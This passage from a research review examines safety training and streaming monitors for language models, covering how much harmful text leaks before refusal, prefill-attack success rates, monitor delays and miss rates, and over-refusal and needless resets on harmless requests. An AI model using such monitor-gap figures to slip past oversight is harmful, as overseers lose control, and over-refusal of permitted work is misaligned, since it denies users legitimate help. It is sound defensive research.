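With $q = 0.02$, the average is 49. The chance that the model writes at least 100 is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. Half the time it writes no more than 34, so a minority of long answers pulls up the average.

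A test that checked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens would give this model a refusal rate of about 64%, but the answers counted as refusals would still contain about 20 new harmful tokens on average.

The same arithmetic shows that one refusal rate can correspond to very different amounts of leakage. The recovery-trained Gemma-2 that Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested refused roughly 55% of requests after 500 harmful tokens. If it had the same chance of stopping at every token, that chance would be about 1.6%, and it would write about 62 more tokens on average. If it instead refused either immediately or never, it would leak nothing new in 55% of cases and the rest of the answer in the others.

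The chance of stopping probably varies in real models. If a model tends to finish its sentence before refusing, the chance is low in the middle of a sentence and higher at the end. The chance also falls as the harmful text gets longer, so a model that hasn't stopped early may go on for longer than the example suggests.

### Checking every 25 or 100 tokens

A provider can limit how much harmful text gets out by checking the answer at regular intervals, as Any-Depth Alignment does with its header checks. If the check always detects harm, the provider shows text immediately, and the harm is equally likely to begin anywhere between two checks, then a check every 25 tokens lets through 13 harmful tokens on average and at most 25. With a check every 100 tokens, the average is about 50 and the maximum is 100.

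A perfect check every 100 tokens therefore lets out about as much harmful text on average as the model in the example, but never more than 100 tokens, whereas the model would exceed that limit about 13% of the time. Checking every 25 tokens cuts the average by about three-quarters but requires four times as many checks.

Real checks miss some harm, and each miss adds a whole interval of harmful text. If each check caught harm 90% of the time, independently of the others, the averages would rise to about 16 and 62 tokens. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because an answer that looks harmless at one check will often look harmless at the next, and the user may then receive all of it.

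### How quickly do streaming monitors react?

Some monitors check every token. Testing them requires knowing where the harm begins, but people often disagree about the exact token. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), annotators therefore marked the first unsafe sentence. The report's streaming monitor raised its first alarm within that sentence in about 86% of 813 unsafe answers. It did worse on a second set of 569 samples that included the model's reasoning, catching the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases. Reasoning text is harder to judge because it is informal and loosely organised. The weaker result on reasoning matters for leakage only if the provider shows the reasoning to users.

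Most monitors of this kind look for text that has already become unsafe. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained theirs to predict where the answer is heading. For a request $x$ and the partial answer $y_{\le t}$, the target is

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,O(x,\; y_{\le t} \oplus z)\,\big]$$

Here $z$ is a possible continuation, $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text, and $O$ is a safety judge's score for the completed answer, from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful. The team estimated this average by having four language models write four continuations each. An opening that usually leads to dangerous instructions gets a high score before any instructions appear, so the monitor can stop some answers before any harmful text gets out.

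On the same 813 answers, the largest version flagged harm on time in 92.6% of cases, flagged it late in 2.5%, and missed it in 4.9%. The comparable Qwen3Guard monitor flagged harm on time in 89.9% and missed it in 7.9%. But "on time" means by the end of the marked sentence, so the user may already have read a complete harmful sentence. The marked sentence was the first one in 91% of the answers, so the test provides little evidence about harm that begins deep in an answer, where recovery training is weakest.

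Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, measured the delay in tokens. Their monitor, ToRA, reuses most of the computation the model does to write each token, and adds less than 4% to the time per token. They compared it with Qwen3Guard and with SingProbe, which reads the model's hidden states. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% or 1% of a set of safe answers, then tested all three on the same 813 unsafe answers.

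| Monitor | Caught, 5% limit | Median delay | Caught, 1% limit | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens |

These delays are short, and the harmful text that gets out may be shorter still. The annotators marked whole sentences, so the delay presumably runs from the start of a sentence, which often opens with harmless words. But the median delay can include only the answers that a monitor caught. At the 1% limit, all three monitors missed at least 39% of the unsafe answers, and a user would have received those in full.

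One of the paper's side experiments shows that the share of answers caught is a poor guide to leakage. A version of ToRA trained without labels showing where the harm began caught 85.0% of the unsafe answers at the 5% limit, slightly more than the standard version, but its median delay was 25 tokens instead of 5. The experiment used a single training run, and all the monitors were run on existing answers rather than used to interrupt a live model.

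### Shares and token counts

Other studies report how much of an answer the monitor processed before stopping it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, found that their monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of the tokens on average, and stopped over 80% of these answers within the first 30% of tokens. Harmful answers in their dataset average about 416 words, and 18% of that is about 75 words, or several sentences.

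Only some of those words would be harmful. The dataset labels about a third of the words in harmful answers as harmful, and these are spread fairly evenly from beginning to end. A language model judged which sentences were harmful, and the labels cover the nouns, verbs and similar words in those sentences. The labels therefore show where harmful sentences occur, but not whether those sentences contain anything useful.

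The monitor stops an answer once it has flagged a set number of tokens. Raising that number from one to ten increased precision (the share of stopped answers that were harmful) from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%.

Percentages are difficult to compare between datasets because answers differ in length. The sentence-by-sentence monitor in *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) read between 4.7% and 26.7% of each unsafe answer before flagging it, depending on the test set. Combining those shares with the average number of tokens saved gives roughly 16 to 23 tokens read on every set, so the percentages varied mainly because some sets had longer answers.

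### Who sees the text before a refusal?

If a chatbot displays each token as it arrives, the user sees everything that a model trained on recovery examples wrote before refusing.

Backtracking can hide the harmful text written before a reset only if the provider holds that text back. In the design by Zhang, Chi and colleagues, the software returns nothing until the answer is finished, which hides all of the discarded text but makes the user wait. If the provider streams the answer instead, the user may read or save the harmful text before the provider can remove it. Someone who runs the model themselves can see the discarded text either way.

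Holding back only the latest tokens is a compromise. Sel and colleagues suggest a small buffer for their version of backtracking, which deletes a stated number of tokens. The buffer has to be at least as long as the deletion, or the user will already have seen some of the deleted text. In the worked example, a buffer of $b$ tokens reduces the average leakage to

$$\frac{(1-q)^{b+1}}{q}$$

With $q = 0.02$, a 40-token buffer reduces the average amount of harmful text that gets out from 49 tokens to about 22, but some still gets out about 44% of the time. A 100-token buffer reduces the average to 6.5 tokens.

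*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a 40-token buffer with a separate safety classifier that checks the answer every 20 tokens, so most text passes two checks before the user sees it. If the classifier finds harm, the software deletes the buffer, has the model criticise what it wrote, and lets it continue from there, with up to five attempts. On Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the share of harmful answers from 12.3% to 4.5% but added an average wait of 57 tokens, including the initial 40. The software can't take back harmful text that has already left the buffer.

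SentGuard holds back each sentence until it passes a check, while the model writes the next one. Averaged over five test sets, it flagged about 80% of unsafe answers at the first sentence, before the user had seen anything, and 90.5% by the second. When it flagged the second sentence, the user would have received one sentence, or about ten tokens on average in the paper's timing test. It wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe answers. Because the checks overlap with the writing, they added only 36 milliseconds to a whole answer at ordinary speeds.

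A full reset discards more text the longer the answer is. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that throwing away pages because of one toxic phrase is wasteful, and trains the model to return to a chosen point instead. If the provider has already shown those pages to the user, a full reset would also remove good text they were reading.

### When does a short fragment matter?

A short fragment can do serious harm if it contains the one fact the user needed, such as a password, a home address or the name of a missing ingredient. Suppose this fact takes ten tokens. A model with a 2% chance of stopping at each token would finish it about 82% of the time. If the provider streams the answer, even a perfect check every 25 tokens would come too late about 64% of the time, and a check every 100 tokens about 91% of the time. To prevent this reliably, the provider has to check the text before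 the user sees it.

A fragment matters much less if the harm depends on a long and complete answer, such as a working program or a procedure in which every step is necessary. The opening of such an answer often just restates the request or lists general considerations. The same model would finish a 300-token procedure only about 0.2% of the time.

Even complete harmful answers may contain little that someone could use. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026), a study of requests written in unusual scripts, used a second model to grade 548 harmful answers that were on topic, and found specific, usable harmful content in only 116 of them. The proportion may differ for other attacks, since models may write worse answers to requests in unusual scripts. The same kind of grading would work on the harmful fragments that recovery-trained models write before they stop.

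Graders should also assess the fragments together if the attacker can try again. Ten answers that each stop after giving a different useful step could together provide most of a procedure, even if a grader would call each one a refusal.

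## Does deeper refusal turn away harmless requests?

Recovery training reduces a model's general ability only slightly, but it may make the model refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). The evidence for this is limited and mixed. In the Any-Depth Alignment study, recovery training apparently made Llama-2 refuse more harmless requests, but not Gemma-2. Another study found large increases in over-refusal, though its training differed from the original method.

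Ability benchmarks barely test for over-refusal because they consist mostly of maths problems, exam questions and programming tasks, few of which look dangerous. A model could score as well on them as before and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

### General ability

Qi and colleagues compared the original Llama-2-7B-Chat with their recovery-trained version on six benchmarks.

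| Benchmark | Subject | Original | Recovery-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 46.3% | 46.6% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 38.3% | 39.6% |
| MATH | Competition maths | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | School maths | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 11.7% | 11.5% |
| AlpacaEval | Ordinary instructions | 51.8% | 49.5% |

The only clear loss was on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. If refusals alone caused the 2.3-point drop, the model must have refused about another 4% of the instructions, since roughly half of those refusals would fall on comparisons it was already losing. Slightly less helpful answers could also have caused the drop, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

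The loss grew with the share of safety examples that had a harmful prefix. The middle columns of this table give the success rates of prefill attacks.

| Share with a harmful prefix | 40 tokens prefilled | 160 tokens prefilled | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 57.0% | 47.9% | 51.8% |
| 25% | 6.4% | 14.8% | 51.2% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 49.5% |
| 75% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 49.0% |
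| 100% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 48.7% |

Raising the share of deep-refusal examples in the safety data from 25% to 50% cut attack success at 160 tokens by 8.1 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.7. Raising it from 50% to 100% cut attack success by only another 1.5 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by another 0.8. At 100%, the safety data contained no ordinary refusals, but the model still gave no harmful answers to plain requests, probably because Llama-2 could already refuse them.

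Backtracking had no consistent effect on general ability. Zhang, Chi and colleagues measured this with MT-Bench, in which a judge scores answers to multi-turn questions. After supervised and preference training, Llama-3-8B scored 7.12 with backtracking and 6.68 without it, while Gemma-2-2B scored 4.96 with it and 5.20 without. The models almost never reset outside the safety tests, so discarded answers can't explain either difference. Both may reflect variation between training runs.

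The amount of safety data seems to matter more than the method, since these models were much less helpful when safety data made up half of the training mix instead of about a tenth.

### A conflict over XSTest

XSTest is a benchmark of 250 harmless requests that contain alarming words or themes, along with some harmful requests for contrast. It tests, for example, whether a model refuses a question about photography because it contains the word "shoot".

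After recovery training, Gemma-2-9B refused 32 XSTest requests (12.8%), compared with 35 (14.0%) for the original model. On seven ability benchmarks, its refusal rate was never more than half a percentage point above the original's. These results, reported by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, don't support their claim that deep alignment substantially increases over-refusal, often to "double-digit rates".

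The claim must therefore rest on Llama-2, the only other model that the team had a recovery-trained version of. The team says elsewhere in the paper that recovery training made Llama-2 more robust but also increased over-refusal. The appendix plots the results for each model but gives no table for Llama-2. The plots also include refusals at different depths in an answer, so some of the increase may come from the model stopping partway through a harmless answer, which is a separate problem.

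Recovery training therefore probably increased over-refusal in Llama-2 but not in Gemma-2. With one model on each side, "often" is too strong.

The same table lists a rate of 0.4% for the linear probe, far lower than for either version of Gemma-2, but this counts only the answers that the probe flagged. The underlying model still refuses 14.0% of the requests by itself, so a user would see at least that many refusals.

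### A direct test on Llama-2

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of harmless training data affects over-refusal. They used a form of recovery training to train two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful requests. One version was also trained on Alpaca's general instructions, and the other on harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. The first four rows of the table show how often each model refused harmless requests, and the last two show how often prefill attacks succeeded.

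| Test | Original | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (ordinary requests) | 7.8% | 33.3% | 12.2% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.2% | 51.2% | 1.0% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless but alarming) | 4.9% | 99.9% | 55.3% |
| Prefill attacks, HEx-PHI | 62.4% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| Prefill attacks, SORRY-Bench | 47.6% | 18.2% | 25.1% |

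Recovery training's very poor result in the Alpaca column conflicts with the original results. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2 on recovery examples and Alpaca instructions, and its maths score fell by only 0.3 points. Refusing half of the maths problems would have cut that score by about half.

Differences in training may explain the conflict. Qi and colleagues paired the Alpaca instructions with the original model's own answers, which helps preserve its behaviour. Xue and colleagues do not mention doing this. Their training loss, as written, also covers the text before the refusal, so it teaches the model to write that text as well as to recover from it.

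The 4.9% baseline on OR-Bench-Hard is also doubtful. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* that the same original model answered only 26.5% of requests from that benchmark, which implies a refusal rate of about 74%. They used GPT-5.1 as the judge, whereas Xue and colleagues searched for typical refusal phrases, but such a large gap needs more explanation than that. If the higher figure is right, over-refusal was already a serious problem before training with Alpaca made it worse.

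Training without recovery examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In the same study, ordinary refusal training with Alpaca raised refusals of maths problems from 0% to 95.8% on a version of Llama-3-8B without its usual safety behaviour. Reinforcement learning on that model left maths unaffected but raised refusals on the harmless half of JailbreakBench from 10% to 67%. Xue and colleagues did not compare recovery examples with ordinary refusals on the same model, so their results can't show which causes more over-refusal.

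The comparison between the two kinds of harmless data is more convincing. The matched set contained 248 requests, compared with roughly 22,000 from Alpaca, yet it led to much less over-refusal on every test. On the harmless half of JailbreakBench, the model trained with the matched set refused less often than the original model. However, the matched set gave somewhat weaker protection against prefills.

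### Why refusals spread

Xue and colleagues attribute refusals of harmless requests to refusal triggers, the harmless parts of harmful requests. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains "can you help me" and "create a video". If the model learns to refuse the whole request, it may associate those phrases with refusal too.

In one test, GPT-4o removed the harmful intent from each training request while changing as little else as possible. For example, a request for instructions on breaking into a filing cabinet became a request for instructions on opening one legally. The original Llama-2 refused 22.2% of the rewritten requests. After recovery training on harmful requests alone, it refused 94.7%, and when harmless data carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 66.9%. For looser rewrites that dropped many of the details, the three rates were 3.2%,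 61.9% and 31.7%. Recovery training therefore increased refusals more for harmless requests that closely resembled the training data.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe this spread mathematically. Suppose one training step teaches a model to give the refusal $y$ to a harmful request $x$. For another request $x'$, the log probabilities of the first token change by approximately

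$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y), \qquad K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\big(\nabla_\theta z(x)\big)^{\top}$$

Here $z$ stands for the logits and $\eta$ for the step size. $G$ describes how the training loss pushes the logits for $x$, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log probability. $K$ is large when the logits for the two requests depend on the weights in similar ways. In that case, learning to refuse one request also makes the model more likely to refuse the other.

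Lu and colleagues estimated $K$ for small sets of requests during ordinary safety training. $K$ between harmful requests and harmless lookalikes (requests that resemble harmful ones) stayed high throughout, so the training taught the model to refuse without teaching it to tell the two apart. Trained on 1,000 refusals and 20,000 ordinary examples, the two larger models gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful requests but refused over 20% of the lookalikes.

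Adding correct answers for the lookalikes may not be enough, according to Chen, Hao and colleagues. They consider how strongly a model prefers refusing a harmless request $x'$ to answering it:

$$m(x') = \log \pi(\text{refusal} \mid x') - \log \pi(\text{helpful answer} \mid x')$$

Let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ be the gradients of the training loss for those two responses, and let $\bar g$ be the average gradient from harmful training examples. A small step on the harmful examples changes the preference by about

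$$\eta\,\big\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; \bar g \big\rangle$$

This is positive if the harmful examples' gradient is more similar to the gradient for refusing $x'$ than to the gradient for answering it, as they found for lookalikes. The harmful examples' gradients were also very similar to one another, so their effects added up. Each step on harmful data can therefore push a lookalike towards refusal, and training on its correct answer has to push it back.

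Both analyses concern ordinary safety training, and Lu and colleagues examined only the first token of an answer. Refusal learned from recovery examples might spread less to harmless requests. These examples teach the model to refuse after a harmful request and up to 100 tokens of harmful text, and a harmless request resembles that combination less than it resembles the harmful request alone. AlpacaEval scores fell as the share of recovery examples rose, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the benchmark doesn't measure refusals directly. A better test would train one copy of a model on ordinary refusals and another on the same number of recovery examples, with the same harmless data for both, and then compare how often each refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

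### How the refusal is worded

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the wording of training answers also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. They divided refusals into a stock statement, such as "I can't help with that request", and the reasons for refusing. They trained base models on different arrangements of the two, using the same 256 harmful requests each time. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest requests that the models answered.

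| Training answers to harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Statement first, then reasons | 39% | 49% |
| Statement in the middle of the reasons | 58% | 57% |
| Statement after the reasons | 60% | 60% |
| Statement only | 48% | 56% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 75% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested action | 80% | 83% |

The models trained on reasons alone answered far more harmless requests but were slightly less safe. On one set of harmful requests, Llama complied with 6% when trained on reasons alone, compared with 2% when its training answers began with the statement. For Mistral, the figures were 6% and 0%. The two kinds of training gave similar results on four tougher safety benchmarks, which include attempts to get around the refusal.

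Repetition seems to cause part of the problem. When every training answer began with "Thank you for asking!" and then gave the reasons, Llama answered only 44% of the XSTest requests instead of 71%. It answered 55% when trained with 15 different refusal statements and 39% with just one, both lower than with none. A fixed opening seems easy for the model to attach to surface features such as the word "kill".

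Kim and Kim's result bears on how developers write recovery examples, although they did not train models to recover. Qi and colleagues took their refusals from Llama-2, which nearly always opens them with one of a few phrases. A recovery could instead explain what is wrong with the particular request, or at least vary its first words. This might reduce over-refusal, but it may also be harder for a model to break off a harmful answer without a familiar phrase to switch to. Tests of such a model would need a judge that reads the whole answer, since a keyword search would miss many of its refusals.

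### Can a model refuse more deeply without refusing more often?

The most direct remedy is to train on lookalikes, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues did this with 500 examples, 100 of which were lookalikes. The share of OR-Bench-Hard requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered rose from 26.5% to 66.0%, but the same training lowered Gemma-7B's share from 62.3% to 58.1%.

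The paper's own method, GOAL, adds two steps. It finds the ten directions that account for most of the harmful examples' gradients and removes them from the gradients of the harmless lookalikes, so the two kinds of example interfere less. It also trains the model to represent harmful requests and lookalikes differently. With GOAL, Llama-2 answered 77.0% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests and Gemma answered 70.1%. Safety on plain harmful requests stayed about the same on Llama-2 and improved on Gemma.

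Lu and colleagues separate harmful and harmless requests before safety training. On 1,319 harmless requests from OR-Bench, this raised the share answered from 34% to 71% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 85% on Llama-3-8B. Safety fell by one or two points. Llama-3-8B also lost five and six points on two sets of science questions, so the separation may have disrupted some of its knowledge.

Neither team reports results for prefill attacks, so it is unclear whether these remedies would weaken a recovery-trained model's ability to stop. They might, because prefills succeeded slightly more often after Xue and colleagues replaced Alpaca with their matched requests. A developer who adds lookalikes to recovery training should repeat the prefill tests afterwards.

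The strongest evidence that deeper alignment need not increase false refusals comes from *FalseReject* (2025), which uses structured reasoning to help models handle harmless requests that look harmful. It reports both deeper alignment and fewer false refusals, though the gain in depth came from the reasoning rather than from recovery examples. RECAP uses recovery to pursue both aims, since it also trains reasoning models to recover from needless refusals.

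Refusal rates for deployed models would not show whether recovery training makes a model refuse harmless requests. A low rate in a system card, the report a company publishes about a new model's safety and abilities, reflects all of the model's training, not just recovery training.

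## How often does a model abandon a safe answer?

In a false abort, unlike an over-refusal, the model accepts the request, writes part of a safe answer, and then stops or starts again. For example, a model writing a scene for a crime novel might produce three good paragraphs and stop when the detective finds the body. Tests of over-refusal can miss false aborts because the model agreed to help at first.

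Backtracking models often abandoned safe answers to harmful test requests, but almost never reset on ordinary tasks. External monitors stop between almost none and more than half of safe answers, depending on the monitor and the test.

### Resets on harmful and ordinary requests

The backtracking models of Zhang, Chi and colleagues reset in 60.6% (Gemma-2-2B) and 49.9% (Llama-3-8B) of their answers to plain harmful requests. Comparable models without backtracking gave unsafe answers to only 10.8% and 5.2% of these requests. If the backtracking models began unsafe answers no more often than that, over 80% of Gemma's resets and about 90% of Llama's were unnecessary. The researchers acknowledge these false positives but don't count them.

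Many of these resets did little harm because the discarded text was itself a refusal. In one of the paper's examples, Llama declined a request, reset, and declined again in different words. In another, which the paper presents as a correct reset, the discarded text only suggested that the user write the tutorial themselves. The reset rates on harmful requests are therefore a poor guide to how often someone with a harmless request would lose a useful answer.

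According to the paper, the models "virtually never" reset on tests unrelated to safety. Its appendix plots Llama's reset rate on requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, but doesn't state the number. The paper describes the added delay on those requests as small, so Llama presumably did reset occasionally. The general training data also came from OpenAssistant, so less familiar kinds of requests might trigger more resets.

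### Trading safety for speed

On the harmful requests, users of the backtracking Llama would have waited about a second longer on average for the first text they could keep. The system also produced usable text about 12% more slowly. Since Llama reset in half of its answers, each reset must have added roughly two seconds.

A provider can reduce these costs by making the reset token less likely. The software adds a negative number $b$, called a logit bias, to the token's logit, which changes its probability relative to any other token $v$ as follows:

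$$\frac{\pi_b(\text{reset})}{\pi_b(v)} = e^{b}\,\frac{\pi(\text{reset})}{\pi(v)}$$

If the software always picks the most likely token, a bias of −5 on the reset token allows a reset only where that token was at least 148 times as likely as any other before the bias. A bias of −20 raises that threshold to about 485 million times.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues tried five bias settings from 0 to −20. A bias of −5 removed most of the delay and throughput loss, and the model stayed about as safe. At −20, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.5% to about 3%. A mild bias therefore seems to remove mostly needless resets, perhaps because the model is more confident about the necessary ones.

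The −20 setting also gives a better estimate of how many resets were needless. About 3% of Llama's answers were unsafe at that setting, and the model would otherwise have reset in 49.9% of its answers. If the setting suppressed practically all resets, at least 94% of those resets would have replaced answers that were going to end safely anyway.

### What does it cost to keep checking?

External checks take time even when they raise no false alarms. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues compared their hidden-state probe with separate 8-billion-parameter guard models. On a 10,000-token answer, a guard took nearly 500 milliseconds per check and used 938 MB of memory, presumably on top of the memory for its own weights. Both time and memory grew in proportion to the length of the answer. The probe took about 25 milliseconds and used 2 to 3 MB at any length.

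Repeated checks widen the gap. Suppose the software pauses a 10,000-token answer every 100 tokens for a check. The probe would add 2.5 seconds in total, while a guard whose time per check rises steadily to 500 milliseconds would add about 25 seconds. The answer takes about 250 seconds to write at 25 milliseconds per token, so the probe would add 1% and the guard 10%. With a check every 25 tokens, the probe would add 4% and the guard 40%.

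This calculation is unfavorable to guards, because it assumes that the guard rereads the whole answer at each check and that the model waits for it. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, 16 checks by their sentence monitor added 576 milliseconds to an answer when the model waited for each check, but only 36 milliseconds when it kept writing. At 320 tokens per second, where a check takes slightly longer than writing the next sentence, the total delay was only 102.5 milliseconds. However, the provider has to pay for a second model, which here has 4 billion parameters.

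The methods also differ in how often they stop safe answers. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues ran each method while Gemma-2-9B answered ordinary benchmark questions, including graduate-level science questions from GPQA. They counted an answer as stopped if any check flagged it.

| Method | MMLU | GPQA | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Rethinking at the header | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
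| Asking the model | 3.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Granite Guardian | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 0.6% |

Llama Guard 4 would have stopped about one in eight answers to general knowledge questions, which is far too many for an ordinary chatbot. The probe and rethinking would have stopped far fewer, though rethinking is less reliable at catching harmful prefills.

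### How false alarms add up

A check that is almost always right can still stop many long answers. As an illustration, suppose each check wrongly flags safe text 0.1% of the time, independently of the other checks. A 2,000-token answer checked every 25 tokens goes through 80 checks, so the chance that at least one of them stops it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{80} \approx 7.7\%$$

To keep this below 1%, the false alarm rate per check would have to be about one in 8,000. Existing guards can have much higher rates. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on screening encrypted requests, Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%) in a single check. Of the same prompts, one other detector rejected one and another rejected three.

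Guards that judge finished answers well can do badly when they check partial ones. Yu and colleagues tested several guards on their own dataset, which includes the model's reasoning and its answer. Llama Guard 3 scored 91.8% on complete responses, on a measure that combines precision and recall. When it checked after every sentence, it flagged 59.4% of the safe responses at some point. A version of Qwen3Guard built for complete responses scored 95.3% but flagged 45.4% of the safe ones. The version built for streaming flagged 12.6%.

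Part of the reason is that an unfinished sentence or argument can look more harmful than the complete one. A proof by contradiction has to state the claim it will refute, and a safety leaflet may have to describe a danger before explaining how to avoid it. The rate of interruption also depends on the guard's threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard for text and images interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers at a threshold chosen to catch harm early. According to the paper, a provider could choose a stricter threshold for interrupting, but the guard would then catch less harm.

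It is unrealistic to assume that the checks are independent, because a guard may react mainly to the request, which is the same at every check. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tests this with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. One streaming guard flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer, although a guard that read the answers but sometimes misjudged them would be expected to do so in some pairs. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

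False alarms in an earlier version of HaloGuard followed a similar pattern, with 37.4% coming within the first three tokens of the answer. If alarms depend mostly on the request, 80 checks stop far fewer answers than in the illustration, but users who ask again trigger the same alarm.

Stopping a response early is useful if the guard has correctly predicted where the answer is heading. Early alarms can look like a strength in a test that contains only harmful answers, but the test must also include safe answers to similar requests to show whether the guard's predictions are correct. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked where the harm began in 300 responses, and two streaming guards tended to intervene before that point. The paper suggests that they were reacting to keywords.

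### Why most stops could be mistakes

Harmful conversations are rare in ordinary use, so even a small false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. For another illustration, suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor stops 95% of harmful conversations and 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful and the monitor stops 95 of them. It also stops 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. The share of stops that are correct is

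$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

The other 91% of stops are false aborts. If the false alarm rate were 0.1%, about 49% of stops would be correct. For 90% to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.01%. On a test set in which half the conversations were harmful, 99% of the original monitor's stops would be correct, so results from such a set can badly mislead a provider.

A second check could help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the two checks together would stop 90 harmful conversations and 10 safe ones. But the second check would probably share some of the first one's mistakes, especially if both react to alarming words. To make a stop less disruptive, the provider could pause the answer and let the model continue if the second check finds nothing wrong.

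The same arithmetic applies to resets. Even if a backtracking model rarely reset in ordinary use, most of the text it discarded there could be safe, although most of what it discarded on a set of harmful requests was unsafe. A needless reset can be milder than a needless stop because the model writes a replacement, and if that is as good as the original, the user loses only time. But the replacement might be a refusal, since the safety examples taught the model to follow a reset with a safe answer to a risky request.

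### Training against needless resets

Some of the preference pairs used by Zhang, Chi and colleagues already discourage needless resets, by contrasting a safe answer with one that shares its opening but then resets and becomes unsafe. With $p$ for the shared opening, $s$ for the rest of the safe answer and $y^-$ for the unsafe one, DPO raises the following quantity relative to its value in the reference model:

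$$\log \pi(s \mid x, p) - \log \pi(\text{reset} \mid x, p) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x, p, \text{reset})$$

The model can raise this quantity by making either the reset or the unsafe answer after it less likely. The unsafe answer has many more tokens than the reset, so small changes in the probability of each token can together outweigh a large change in the probability of the reset. Making each of 100 tokens 10% less likely has the same effect as making the reset about 38,000 times less likely. Training on these pairs may therefore teach the model to write safely after a reset without doing much to prevent needless resets.

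The paper suggests, but doesn't test, pairs in which the worse answer resets from safe text to another safe answer. These pairs would at least mark resetting from safe text as a mistake. But the model could again learn to change the text after the reset instead of resetting less often, which would make safe replacements less likely. Developers could avoid this by ending the worse answer at the reset token, so that the pair compares only resetting with continuing. They would also need to include harmless requests with alarming content, because a needless reset would do the most harm there.

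Sel and colleagues use a reinforcement learning reward that penalises needless backtracking, but they don't report how often their trained models still backtrack needlessly.

### Retracting only part of an answer

A false abort does less damage if the model discards less text. Suppose a model has written 800 tokens of a safe answer when it mistakes a 20-token sentence for harmful text. A full reset discards all 800 tokens, which took 20 seconds to write at 40 tokens per second. Deleting only the sentence loses half a second of writing, plus the time to write a replacement.

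*Backtracking for Safety* introduced BSAFE, a method in which the model emits a special token, repeats the passage to be removed, and then writes a replacement. On 100 answers that began helpfully and then turned harmful, attacks on Gemma-2-9B succeeded 9% of the time with BSAFE and 45% with a full reset. The test answers had the same form as BSAFE's training data, which probably favoured BSAFE.

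In the later method of Sel and colleagues, the model gives only the number of tokens to delete instead of repeating the passage, which saved about 73 tokens per correction. They estimate that this saves 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model and 5 to 10 seconds on a phone or similar device.

BSAFE also shows why developers should measure the quality of ordinary answers. Its training changed scores on two maths benchmarks by at most half a point. But when Sel and colleagues generated training data the same way and tested the resulting model on real chatbot requests, a judge preferred its answers to an ordinary chat model's only 28.2% of the time. They blame generic, low-quality training answers. A model trained on their own data, which start from good answers, was preferred 49.4% of the time.

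Partial retraction can introduce errors that are harder to notice than those from a full reset, which produces a complete new answer. If a model mistakenly deletes a safety warning or a line of code, the answer may still read smoothly.

### Long documents, fiction and security work

The published tests leave out many of the tasks where false aborts would matter most. Zhang, Chi and colleagues measured resets on ordinary conversations, and *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tests for false alarms on maths, programming, science and general instructions. None of these tests focuses on fiction, security work or documents of several thousand tokens. XSTest's questions contain alarming words, but they are short.

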